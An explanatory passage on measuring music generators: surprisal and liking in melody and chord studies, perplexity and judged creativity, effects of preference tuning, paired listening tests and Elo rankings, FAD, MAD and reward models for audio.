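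The model, IDyOM, counts how often note sequences of different lengths occur and uses the counts to predict the pitch and timing of the next note. One part learned from 903 folk songs and Bach chorales, and another learns from the current melody as it unfolds. These parts correspond to Huron's schematic and dynamic expectations. The model combines their predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more certain at that moment.

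For each melody, Gold and colleagues averaged the surprisal of the notes under IDyOM, giving longer notes more weight. Without the weighting, this average would be the logarithm of the melody's perplexity. They also averaged the entropy of IDyOM's predictions to measure uncertainty.

Liking followed an inverted U for both measures, but the hump for surprise was slight. The curve explained 26.3 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 25.3 percent for a straight downward line. Both figures also include differences between people, some of whom rated everything higher. The published coefficients put the peak about 1.2 standard deviations below the average surprise of the melodies. Predicted liking falls more than ten times as far between the peak and two standard deviations above the average as it does between the peak and two standard deviations below the average. Gold and colleagues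 point out that they used no very simple stimuli, such as scales or repeated tones, so they had little data on highly predictable music.

In a second experiment, 27 other people heard 12 of the melodies seven times each. Liking again followed an inverted U, this time peaking at the average surprise of the 12 melodies. Individual results varied a lot, with the fitted curve bending downwards for 31 of the 43 people in the first experiment and 23 of the 27 in the second.

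IDyOM's surprisal is also only a rough measure of how surprising listeners find a whole melody. *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition* (Pearce, 2018) reports that it explains up to 83 percent of the variation in people's pitch expectations. But when 24 other listeners rated how unexpected Gold and colleagues' melodies were, average surprisal explained only 13 percent of the variation in their ratings.

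### Chords: surprise together with uncertainty

Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, studied single chords instead of whole excerpts. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (Cheung, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in more detail. The researchers took 30 chord progressions from US chart hits, removed the melody, words and original rhythm, and transposed them to C major. Each progression had 30 to 38 chords lasting 2.4 seconds each, and 39 listeners rated how pleasant the chords were.

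Listeners gave chords high ratings for pleasantness when the context pointed clearly to a certain chord and a very different one came, or when the context left many chords possible and a fairly expected one came. The same amount of surprise could therefore be pleasant or not, depending on how uncertain the listener had been.

Averaging surprisal discards how each chord's surprisal combines with the model's confidence before it. Suppose one passage has a 6-bit chord where the model was confident and a 2-bit chord where it was uncertain, the two pleasant combinations. Another has a 0.2-bit chord where the model was confident and a 7.8-bit chord where it was uncertain. Both passages average 4 bits per chord, a perplexity of 16.

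### Replications and null results

The joint effect of uncertainty and surprise has held up somewhat better than the inverted U for surprise. It was already visible in the 2019 melody experiment. When melodies were uncertain, people liked the least surprising ones best, but when melodies were more stable, they liked low and medium surprise about equally. The interaction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

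Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, then had 24 new listeners use a joystick to rate 50 of the same melodies while in a brain scanner. The interaction between uncertainty and surprise was now clearly significant. The best-liked melodies combined low uncertainty with intermediate surprise, or high uncertainty with low surprise. Taken separately, liking peaked at intermediate uncertainty and fell as surprise increased. For surprise, a curve fit no better than a straight line. Because the melodies were reused, the experiment doesn't show whether the results extend to other melodies.

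Other results are similarly mixed. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, an inverted U and a straight line fitted the non-musicians' ratings about equally well, perhaps because the melodies covered a narrow range of surprise. *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* supports the inverted U. Changing the set of melodies shifted people's ratings, but the relationship between liking and predictability stayed much the same. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* found that surprising moments in three real pieces were associated with both increases and decreases in pleasantness.

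#### Changing a single note

The clearest evidence against a preferred middle level of predictability comes from Korkor and colleagues, who made versions of short melodies by replacing one note with less and less probable pitches, according to IDyOM. Listeners rated how much they liked each version and how surprising it was, and said whether it contained an error.

| Experiment | Listeners | Music | Liking as surprise increased |
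|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2019, first | 43 | 55 real melodies | Slight hump, then a long fall |
| Gold and colleagues, 2019, second | 27 | 12 of the same melodies, repeated | Rose, then fell |
| Gold and colleagues, 2023 | 24 | 50 of the same melodies | Fell |
| Korkor and colleagues, first | 182 | 10 short classical-style melodies, one note changed | Fell |
| Korkor and colleagues, second | 93 | 8 such melodies | Fell |
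| Korkor and colleagues, third | 105 | 9 jazz phrases, one note changed | Fell |

People liked the most predictable versions best in all three of Korkor and colleagues' experiments. In the first, surprisal explained 61 percent of the differences in average liking between the 200 versions.

The design probably made surprises less welcome than they would be in a concert. The melodies were short and simple, so an odd note stood out and there was no time to develop it. Participants in the first experiment were also told that the player was a student improviser who might make mistakes. A program chose the replacement notes by probability alone, without checking whether they made musical sense. The results show that people dislike improbable notes of this kind, but they may respond differently to improbable notes chosen by a composer.

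### Familiarity, training and style

In Gold and colleagues' second experiment, hearing the same melodies seven times lowered liking overall, probably through boredom, but did not change the shape of the curve, even though familiarity could make complex music easier to follow. Repetition tends to raise liking when other music or several days separate the hearings, so one session may be too short to show how a listener comes to love a difficult piece.

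Korkor and colleagues also found that familiarity had little effect on liking. Hearing the original melodies beforehand did not change how steeply liking fell as surprise increased. Playing a jazz phrase three times in a row made it less surprising, but listeners did not like it more.

In Gold and colleagues' first experiment, people with higher scores for musical sophistication tended to prefer less surprising melodies, and their liking was more concentrated around one level of surprise. Sophistication explained only 10 to 15 percent of these differences between people. In the second experiment, years of playing an instrument made no significant difference to the liking curve, and Korkor and colleagues found no effect of training on liking in any of their three experiments.

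Musical style affected what listeners heard as a mistake. In Korkor and colleagues' second experiment, listeners were more likely than not to hear an error when IDyOM gave the note a probability below about 1 in 380. For jazz phrases, the threshold was about 1 in 1,100. The two experiments used different participants and the difference was only just significant, but it makes sense that people allow more odd notes in jazz. However, listeners' liking fell as surprise increased in much the same way for both styles.

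### Notes and chords are not audio tokens

We can't assume that these results hold for the perplexity of an audio model. IDyOM gives each note one surprisal value, however long the note lasts. MusicGen represents a two-second note with 400 tokens, whose surprisal also depends on the instrument, the recording and background noise. The melody experiments removed most of this variation in sound by using one synthesised flute.

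Listeners also respond to the sound itself. Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared models that work on sound with IDyOM, which works on chord symbols, and had 25 people rate the surprise of chords as they listened. Sound and learned chord patterns each independently helped predict the ratings, but the learned patterns explained more than twice as much of the variation. An audio model's surprisal may therefore include both influences, along with details that listeners hardly notice.

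### Stories and judged creativity

In writing, people often treat high perplexity as a sign of originality, because clichés are easy to predict. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested this on 200 short stories. Users of a Reddit writing forum wrote 100 of them, and five recent language models wrote 20 each. People and a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including originality, novelty, surprise, fluency and overall creativity. None of the raters knew who had written each story.

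Perplexity correlated negatively with all 11 of Llama's ratings. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty and weak for surprise and creativity. But Llama produced both the perplexity values and the ratings, so this result shows only that Llama tends to give higher ratings to text on which its own perplexity is lower.

The correlation may also come partly from the difference between human and AI stories. Llama gave every AI story the top mark for originality and creativity, while the human stories averaged 4.68 and 4.90 respectively. If the AI stories also had lower perplexity, as seems likely, combining the two groups would produce a negative correlation even if perplexity were unrelated to the ratings within each group. Among the AI stories alone, perplexity had a very weak positive correlation with Llama's ratings. Among the human stories the correlation was negative, so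 the difference between the groups is probably not the whole explanation.

On the human-written stories, Llama's surprise ratings were also almost unrelated to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.01. Its creativity ratings correlated mainly with how detailed a story was, whereas people's correlated with novelty, originality and surprise.

#### What the human readers thought

For the human ratings, 115 people gave 441 ratings. For this comparison, Tutone and colleagues computed perplexity with a different model, the base version of Llama-3-8B. The correlations were again mostly negative, but all were weak. The strongest were −0.23 for effectiveness, meaning how well a story achieves its aim, and −0.21 for elaboration. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the rankings.

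Higher perplexity went with lower ratings in the human-written stories, especially for fluency and effectiveness, but the relationship was negligible in the AI stories. One explanation is that amateur writers differ a lot in how smoothly they write, and clumsy sentences raise perplexity and lower ratings. Current language models nearly always write fluently, so there is less variation in fluency for perplexity to detect.

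The ratings are noisy, with only about two per story, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. In addition, 91 percent of the raters were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in an Italian translation made by a language model. Many raters may have read the translation instead of the text used to compute perplexity, and the translation may have smoothed over clumsy passages. The study gives no reason to use either high or low perplexity as a creativity score, but it is too noisy to rule out a modest relationship.

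### What preference tuning does to approval and variety

Training on people's preferences has a downside because people don't like predictable text in every respect. Their preferences usually concern one output at a time, so a model can get better at pleasing people with each output while its outputs become more alike.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose human composers use four endings for a song equally often, and a base model has learned to do the same. Listeners prefer ending A to each of the others 60 percent of the time and have no preference among the rest. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Feng and colleagues used for their song generator, has an ideal solution of this form:

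tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward is a score for each ending. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that listeners prefer one ending to the other, here ln(60/40), or ln 1.5. The setting β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. When β is 0.1, a common value, ending A becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as each of the other endings.

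| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ending A | 25% | 95% |
| Preferred to the untuned model's output | 50% | 57% |
| Effective number of endings | 4 | 1.3 |
| Perplexity on human endings | 4 | 22 |

Approval rises by only seven percentage points, yet variety almost disappears. Perplexity on human music gets much worse because composers still use the other three endings. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, and real listeners disagree in more complicated ways. Yang and colleagues found a change in the same direction in language models, where the branching factor was usually two to five times lower in tuned models than in base models, though preference tuning caused only part of that difference.

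*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared base language models with their tuned versions on tasks that need unpredictable output, and the base models did better. Tuned models picked 7 too often when asked for a random number, and they became almost completely predictable in some situations in games such as rock-paper-scissors. In creative writing, tuning favoured pleasantness over originality.

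Tuning the generator in the example will probably make someone who hears one song a little happier, but someone who asks for ten will usually get nine or ten with the same ending. Ratings of single songs would miss this repetition, and the story ratings from Tutone and colleagues have the same limitation. People rated the AI stories slightly higher than the human ones for authenticity and elaboration, with no significant difference in creativity. But they rated one story at a time, so the results don't show whether the 100 AI stories were more alike than the 100 human ones.

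### Aiming for a middle level of surprise

A developer could aim for a moderate perplexity instead of the lowest one. Sampling methods such as Mirostat make this possible, but choosing the target is difficult. Gold and colleagues used the same model and many of the same melodies in all their experiments, but their results differed. Enjoyment peaked at a surprise level well below the average in the first experiment and at the average in the second, and it had no peak in the third.

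Matching even a well-chosen target perplexity would not show whether a melody's surprises are good or bad. If 14 notes of a 16-note melody have a surprisal of 1 bit each and the other two have 9 bits each, the average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same whether the two improbable notes were a bold leap that the composer develops in the next phrase or wrong notes.

Accounting for the model's uncertainty would not necessarily distinguish the leap from the mistake. Two pitches with the same probability at the same point in a melody have the same surprisal, and the entropy before them is also the same. The difference may become clear only later, if the music returns to the leap in a way that makes it fit.

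Two results on confident predictions seem to conflict. In Cheung and colleagues' study of pop songs, chords that broke a confident expectation were among the most pleasant. In Li and colleagues' analysis of rated clips, those with a larger share of tokens that broke MusicGen's confident predictions tended to get lower ratings, even though excess surprise overall was weakly associated with higher ratings. The experiments differ in many ways, including the use of chords in one and audio tokens in the other. But one reason for the conflict may be that songwriters had chosen every chord Cheung's listeners heard, and the songs had already been hits, while an unexpected token in a generated clip may be either a good idea or a glitch.

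## Judging a music generator by human preference

Listeners can often tell at once whether an unexpected note is a good idea or a glitch, which a perplexity score cannot show. Researchers usually collect these judgments with a blind paired test. Listeners hear two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which generator made which, and choose the one they prefer.

Instead of choosing between two clips, listeners can rate each one, for example from 1 to 5. But one person's 3 may be another's 4, and a listener's scale can shift during a session. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that paired choices avoid this problem because listeners don't have to share a scale.

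### Setting up the test

The prompts and generation settings should be final before anyone hears a clip. Each generator should get the same number of attempts, normally one. M-A-P's *YuE2 · Frontier Music with Symbolic Planning* (2026) reports that the song generator YuE2 beats Suno v5 by 6.96 to 6.87 on a song benchmark, but with the best of eight attempts. A reader can't interpret that lead without knowing whether Suno also had eight attempts.

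Loudness needs matching because people tend to prefer the louder of two similar clips. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis moves each track towards a common loudness with a single volume change, which preserves the contrast between quiet and loud passages, according to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The company also converts all tracks to the same MP3 format and removes artwork and other data that could reveal the source.

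Clip length can decide the result, since ten seconds may show a generator's sound but not its handling of musical form. If the generators produce different lengths, evaluators can cut the clips to match, but the choice of excerpt then matters. Grötschla and colleagues took the ten seconds with the highest average energy from longer tracks to avoid silent passages. This may have helped the generators of full songs, whose excerpts probably came from the most intense part of each song.

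The order of the two clips should be random, ideally with some listeners hearing each pair in one order and others in the reverse. Music Arena is a public website for comparing music generators. In *Music Arena*, a conference talk about the site, Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025) report that the median listening time for the first track was three times that for the second.

The listeners should resemble the people whose preferences matter. A panel of young streaming users may suit a consumer app but not a tool for film composers. Including a pair of clips with an obvious answer, such as good music against white noise, also helps identify listeners who aren't paying attention.

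Musical quality and fit to the prompt need separate questions. A generator asked for heavy metal may produce a lovely piano ballad, and with only one question, each listener has to decide how much the mismatch matters. A study can ask "Which clip do you prefer?" without showing the prompt, and show it when asking "Which clip fits this description better?"

The overall win rate can hide large differences between prompts. A generator that wins 80 percent of votes on pop prompts and 30 percent on jazz prompts wins 55 percent overall if the two are equally common. The analysis should therefore also include win rates by prompt and by listener. A bootstrap for the confidence interval should resample whole listeners and whole prompts, for the same reason that a perplexity test should resample whole pieces.

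### How many votes are enough?

Suppose people really prefer generator A in a share p of comparisons. The number of independent votes needed to distinguish this from 50 percent is:

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. For a 55 percent preference, the formula gives (0.980 + 0.418) / 0.05, or about 28, and squaring this gives about 780 votes. Halving the margin over 50 percent roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

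Votes from the same person are not independent, though, because someone who dislikes one generator's singing will tend to vote against it every time. If 40 people give 20 votes each, and one person's votes have a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the effective number is:

800 / (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 410

Getting the equivalent of 780 independent votes would take about 1,520 votes from 76 people casting 20 each, or about 860 votes from 287 people casting three each. Using too few prompts causes the same problem, because even thousands of votes on a single prompt can't show which generator is better on other prompts.

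### Elo ratings and a 16-point lead

With more than two generators, researchers usually turn the votes into Elo ratings. A difference of d points between two generators corresponds to this expected win rate for the higher-rated one:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Elo gap | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 3,700 |
| 35 | 55% | 780 |
| 100 | 64% | 98 |
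| 200 | 76% | 27 |

Chess ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Grötschla and colleagues updated ratings the same way but shuffled the votes 10,000 times and averaged the results. Artificial Analysis instead uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit all the ratings at once, finding those that make the observed votes most probable, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

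In November 2026, ACE Music v1, a Chinese song generator, entered the company's vocal ranking in first place. It had 1160 points to Suno v6's 1144, according to *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an enthusiastic report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A 16-point lead means listeners would choose ACE over Suno in about 52 of 100 direct comparisons.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* gives the intervals for the other models. These are some of its ratings from early November, before ACE joined:

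| Model | Elo | 95% interval | Possible ranks | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 1126 to 1162 | 1–2 | 3,037 |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 1114 to 1150 | 1–2 | 3,151 |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 1084 to 1120 | 3 | 3,107 |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | Fixed reference | 7–12 | 3,299 |

ACE's score falls inside Suno v6's interval, but overlap alone doesn't show that the two models are tied. The intervals of Suno v6-mini and Mureka V9.5 also overlap, yet Mureka ranks firmly third.

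Because MiniMax Music 3.0 has a fixed rating, each interval measures the uncertainty in the difference between a model's rating and MiniMax's. The rating difference between any two models with similar numbers of votes should have a similar uncertainty, roughly ±18 points. If ACE has as many votes as the others, its lead over the second-place model could be from −2 to 34 points, so the top two could be in either order.

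Settling whether listeners prefer ACE to Suno would take about 3,700 direct votes between them. If all 14 models meet equally often, each would need about 7,000 votes, since most of those votes would be against other opponents and provide only indirect evidence. DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜* attributes ACE's win partly to chance and notes that Suno v6 still led the instrumental ranking with 1148 points.

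The vocal ranking reflects the lyrics as well as the sound of the singing. Artificial Analysis supplies no lyrics, so each system has to write its own, and a listener may vote for the better words. Tracks last about three minutes, but listeners can vote after hearing ten seconds of each.

Scores from different rankings are not comparable. In September 2026, Mureka V9 led Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* with 1177 points, and it scored 1063 in the November vocal ranking. The two rankings cover different music and use different reference models. Their intervals also differ, with about ±13 points for 3,000 votes in the older ranking and ±18 in the newer one. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its method so that each interval includes the uncertainty in every other model's rating.

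### What two large collections of votes offer

Grötschla and colleagues at ETH Zurich generated 500 clips with each of 12 models, using prompts that combined three tags for genre, instrument or mood. For the listening test, they chose 100 prompts and added a real track with matching tags to each prompt's 12 clips. Each set of 13 had 78 possible pairs, which made 7,800 pairs across the 100 prompts. Listeners judged preference and fit to the prompt separately, for a total of 15,600 comparisons.

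More than 2,500 people took part, and each answered only three questions of each kind, so no one person's taste could affect the results much. All were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used music streaming services. Suno v3.5 came first for both preference and fit. In the preference test, Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio all beat the real tracks, which came from MTG-Jamendo, a public research collection. Participants heard only ten-second instrumental excerpts, so this doesn't show that people would prefer generated songs to real ones in general.

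Each pair of models was compared only 100 times per question, so a single win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The overall ratings are more reliable because every model appeared in 1,200 preference comparisons.

A study like this also goes out of date as new models appear. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a site of the same name that collects votes continuously instead. Visitors write their own prompts and hear two tracks, then choose either one, call it a tie or reject both.

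The site waits for both generators to finish, so a faster one gains no advantage, and hides the length of each track. Visitors can vote once they have listened to each track for four seconds. The site also records every time a visitor plays or pauses a track, which can show how long they listened before voting. Monthly releases of this data are planned.

Visitors ask for music they want, so their votes are more realistic than a paid panel's. But they choose whether to take part, and the site's developers expect many to be Americans and AI enthusiasts. Many votes also express no clear preference. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,800 comparisons from the site and kept 1,340 after removing failed generations, ties and votes that rejected both tracks.

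### Comparing collections of clips automatically

Collecting thousands of votes for every training run is too expensive, so developers use automatic measures between rounds of voting. Some of these measures compare a collection of generated clips with real music, and others score one clip at a time.

#### Fréchet Audio Distance

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) is the most common measure for collections. A neural network first turns each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its sound. The calculation then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of each collection and measures the distance between the two:

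FAD = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr( Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½ )

The letter g stands for generated music and r for real music. μ is the average embedding, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how the embeddings spread around the average. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding were a single number, FAD would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

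How well FAD agrees with listeners depends heavily on the network that makes the embeddings. Grötschla and colleagues published FAD scores for their 12 models with five networks. The table gives the rank correlations between low FAD and high human preference, calculated from those scores:

| Network | What it was trained for | Rank correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP, music version | Matching sound with text | 0.85 |
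| CLAP, general version | Matching sound with text | 0.79 |
| PANN | Classifying sounds | 0.57 |
| EnCodec | Compressing audio | 0.53 |
| VGGish | Classifying sounds | 0.48 |

With only 12 models, these correlations are imprecise, and the true correlation for the one estimated at 0.85 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.96. Even the best version misses large differences in human preference. It gives Suno v3.5 and the largest MusicGen nearly the same distance (0.237 and 0.240), though the human ratings imply that people would choose Suno about 75 percent of the time.

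A poor generator can also get a perfect FAD score. Suppose the embedding is one number, and the embeddings of real music have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that produces only two clips equally often, one embedded at −1 and the other at +1, has the same mean and standard deviation. Its FAD is therefore 0, the same as that of a generator that copies the real collection.

#### MAUVE Audio Divergence

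MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD) doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution. It sorts the embeddings of real and generated clips into clusters and compares the share of each collection in every cluster. This gives a MAUVE score, as for text, and MAD is its negative logarithm:

MAD = −ln(MAUVE)

If the cluster shares match exactly, MAUVE is 1 and MAD is 0. The two-clip generator would score badly because it would leave most clusters empty. But a generator with one clip for each cluster, repeated in the right proportions, could get a perfect score. Copying the real collection would get a perfect score here too.

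Ma and colleagues describe MAD as agreeing better than FAD with human perception. A developer could still report progress or decline depending on the measure chosen. In the TuneJury experiments, Kim and colleagues generated up to 32 clips per prompt with four generators and kept the clip that scored highest on an automatic measure of preference. When they chose from four clips instead of taking the first, FAD with CLAP embeddings improved for both MusicGen models, while FAD with MERT, a network trained on music, got worse. MAD also used MERT, but it was better for all four generators with 32 clips than with one.

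### Scores trained on listeners' choices

A reward model predicts which clip people will prefer. TuneJury, for example, gives each clip a score s, based on its sound and the prompt, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, except that the scores come from the clips themselves, so the model can score clips that nobody has voted on. TuneJury was trained on about 17,500 pairs. On 2,035 pairs outside its training data, it chose the listeners' favourite 71 percent of the time. Its accuracy was no better than chance when the two scores were almost equal, and about 97 percent when they differed most.

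Other scorers perform similarly. This table shows how often each agreed with human choices in two sets of comparisons, one from CMI-Pref, which Ma and colleagues collected from 31 annotators, and one from Music Arena:

| Scorer | CMI-Pref | Music Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobox, production quality | 73.8% | 67.5% |
| SongEval model, trained on experts' ratings | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, general-purpose model | 65.8% | 68.9% |
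| CMI-RM, reward model | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| TuneJury, reward model | 71.4% | 71.9% |

CMI-RM has an advantage on CMI-Pref because part of its training data came from the same collection. The margin of error on CMI-Pref's 500 test pairs is also about four percentage points.

When three annotators judged the CMI-Pref test pairs again, they agreed with the original choices on musicality 75 percent of the time. A scorer that always predicted the majority choice could do better, because single votes are noisy. If every annotator sides with the majority 85.5 percent of the time on every pair, two annotators agree on about 75 percent of pairs, and this scorer matches 85.5 percent of votes. But if half the pairs have an obvious answer and annotators choose at random on the other half, they still agree 75 percent of the time, and no scorer can exceed 75 percent. The real limit is probably between these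 values, so the best scorers may already be fairly close to it.

Average loss can fall when white noise replaces music, a serious failure that reward models avoid. TuneJury scores noise and silence well below real music. But in a test with four generators and real tracks, it put the generators in the same order as human ratings of musicality but ranked the real music third, although people had ranked it first. It also predicts ratings of musicality much better (rank correlation 0.61) than ratings of fit to the prompt (0.25).

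A new generator can also sound different from those in the training data, and the model may then score all its clips too high or too low. Kim and colleagues corrected for this with a small number of new votes, using about 1/25 as much data as retraining needed.

#### What happens when a generator pursues the score

A score that works well for checking clips can become less reliable once a generator is trying to raise it. Kim and colleagues had a small generator produce 900 clips, kept the 90 with the highest TuneJury scores and trained the generator further on those. They repeated the experiment with three learning rates, which control how strongly training changes the model:

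| Version | Average TuneJury score | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | −0.262 | 1.758 |
| Low learning rate | −0.096 | 2.051 |
| Middle learning rate | 0.107 | 2.041 |
| High learning rate | 0.154 | 2.427 |

The reward rose in every case, but the clips moved further from real music. When Kim and colleagues repeated the cycle at the low rate, the reward collapsed to below its starting value by the third round. Nobody compared the results by listening, so the experiment doesn't establish whether people would have preferred the higher-scoring clips.

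The outcome may depend on how much room for improvement there is. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues left the generators unchanged and adjusted the random noise they start from to raise the reward. For TangoFlux, which began with a low average reward, the clips also moved closer to real music and fitted their prompts better. For a small version of Stable Audio, which began with a higher reward, the clips moved further from real music and fitted their prompts less well.

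*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with the same small generator Kim and colleagues trained. The generator receives a target preference score as an extra input. The best design lowered FAD with CLAP embeddings from 0.377 to 0.337 and improved fit to the prompt. Both measures are automatic, and part of the gain may come from the further training the design requires.

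Ma and colleagues asked listeners to judge clips selected with their reward model. They generated ten clips per prompt with two small generators and used the model to select the best. Selection helped, but for one generator, choosing from ten was hardly better than choosing from three. Listeners still preferred real music to both generators' selected clips. Selecting for preference can also reduce variety, as preference tuning does.

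### Preference and popularity at Suno

Suno has far more listeners to draw on than any academic study. But its chief executive says in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview (*Suno's Mikey Shulman*) that the size of a new model's lead in listener comparisons isn't necessarily much correlated with how many people adopt it or how much the product grows. That lead may be 10 or 15 percent over the old model.

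This is a company's own account, published by a venture capital investor, and it includes no data, but it is plausible. Shulman says that on any given day, 90 percent of Suno's users make something. They may care about speed, control over the result or hearing their own voice in a song, and a blind vote between two finished tracks measures none of these.

Shulman's account of Suno's early choices also shows how a test can measure the wrong thing for a particular product. Suno chose next-token models over diffusion because it wanted complete songs, even though competitors' audio was much crisper. He says people could recognise a Suno song within one second by its poor sound. A test with very short clips would probably have favoured the competitors, even if users wanted whole songs.

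Different users may also want different models, which a single average preference score would hide. Shulman (2026) says in *Introducing v6* that Suno released three versions of v6 because some creators want precision while others want to be surprised. The company also holds weekly writing camps with musicians to learn how they use its tools.

Suno v6's standing depends on the test. It led the Artificial Analysis vocal ranking in early November, but it scored 6.56 on M-A-P's song benchmark, below the older v5's 6.87. Neither result shows which version Suno's users would rather work with. Finding that out requires usage data, ideally from an experiment that randomly assigns users to versions, because people who choose a new model may differ from those who stay with the old one.

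Suno also uses preference data to train its models. Shulman says the company couldn't have developed the methods it uses without data on this scale. A model tuned on its users' votes will probably do well in further votes from the same users, so a fair comparison needs new prompts and listeners who didn't supply the training data.

### Choosing a measure for the job

| Job | Measure | Main precaution |
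|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training | Held-out perplexity | Keep the test pieces and tokens the same |
| Finding faults within a clip | Surprisal and entropy at each moment | Listen to the marked passages, since a surprise may be deliberate |
| Screening many clips | A reward model | Check a sample by ear, especially after optimising for the score |
| Screening versions of a generator | FAD and MAD, with more than one kind of embedding | Look for copying and repetition separately |
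| Ranking the best candidates | A blind paired listening test | Collect enough votes from enough people and prompts |
| Deciding what to release | Usage data from a randomised trial | Follow users long enough for the novelty to wear off |
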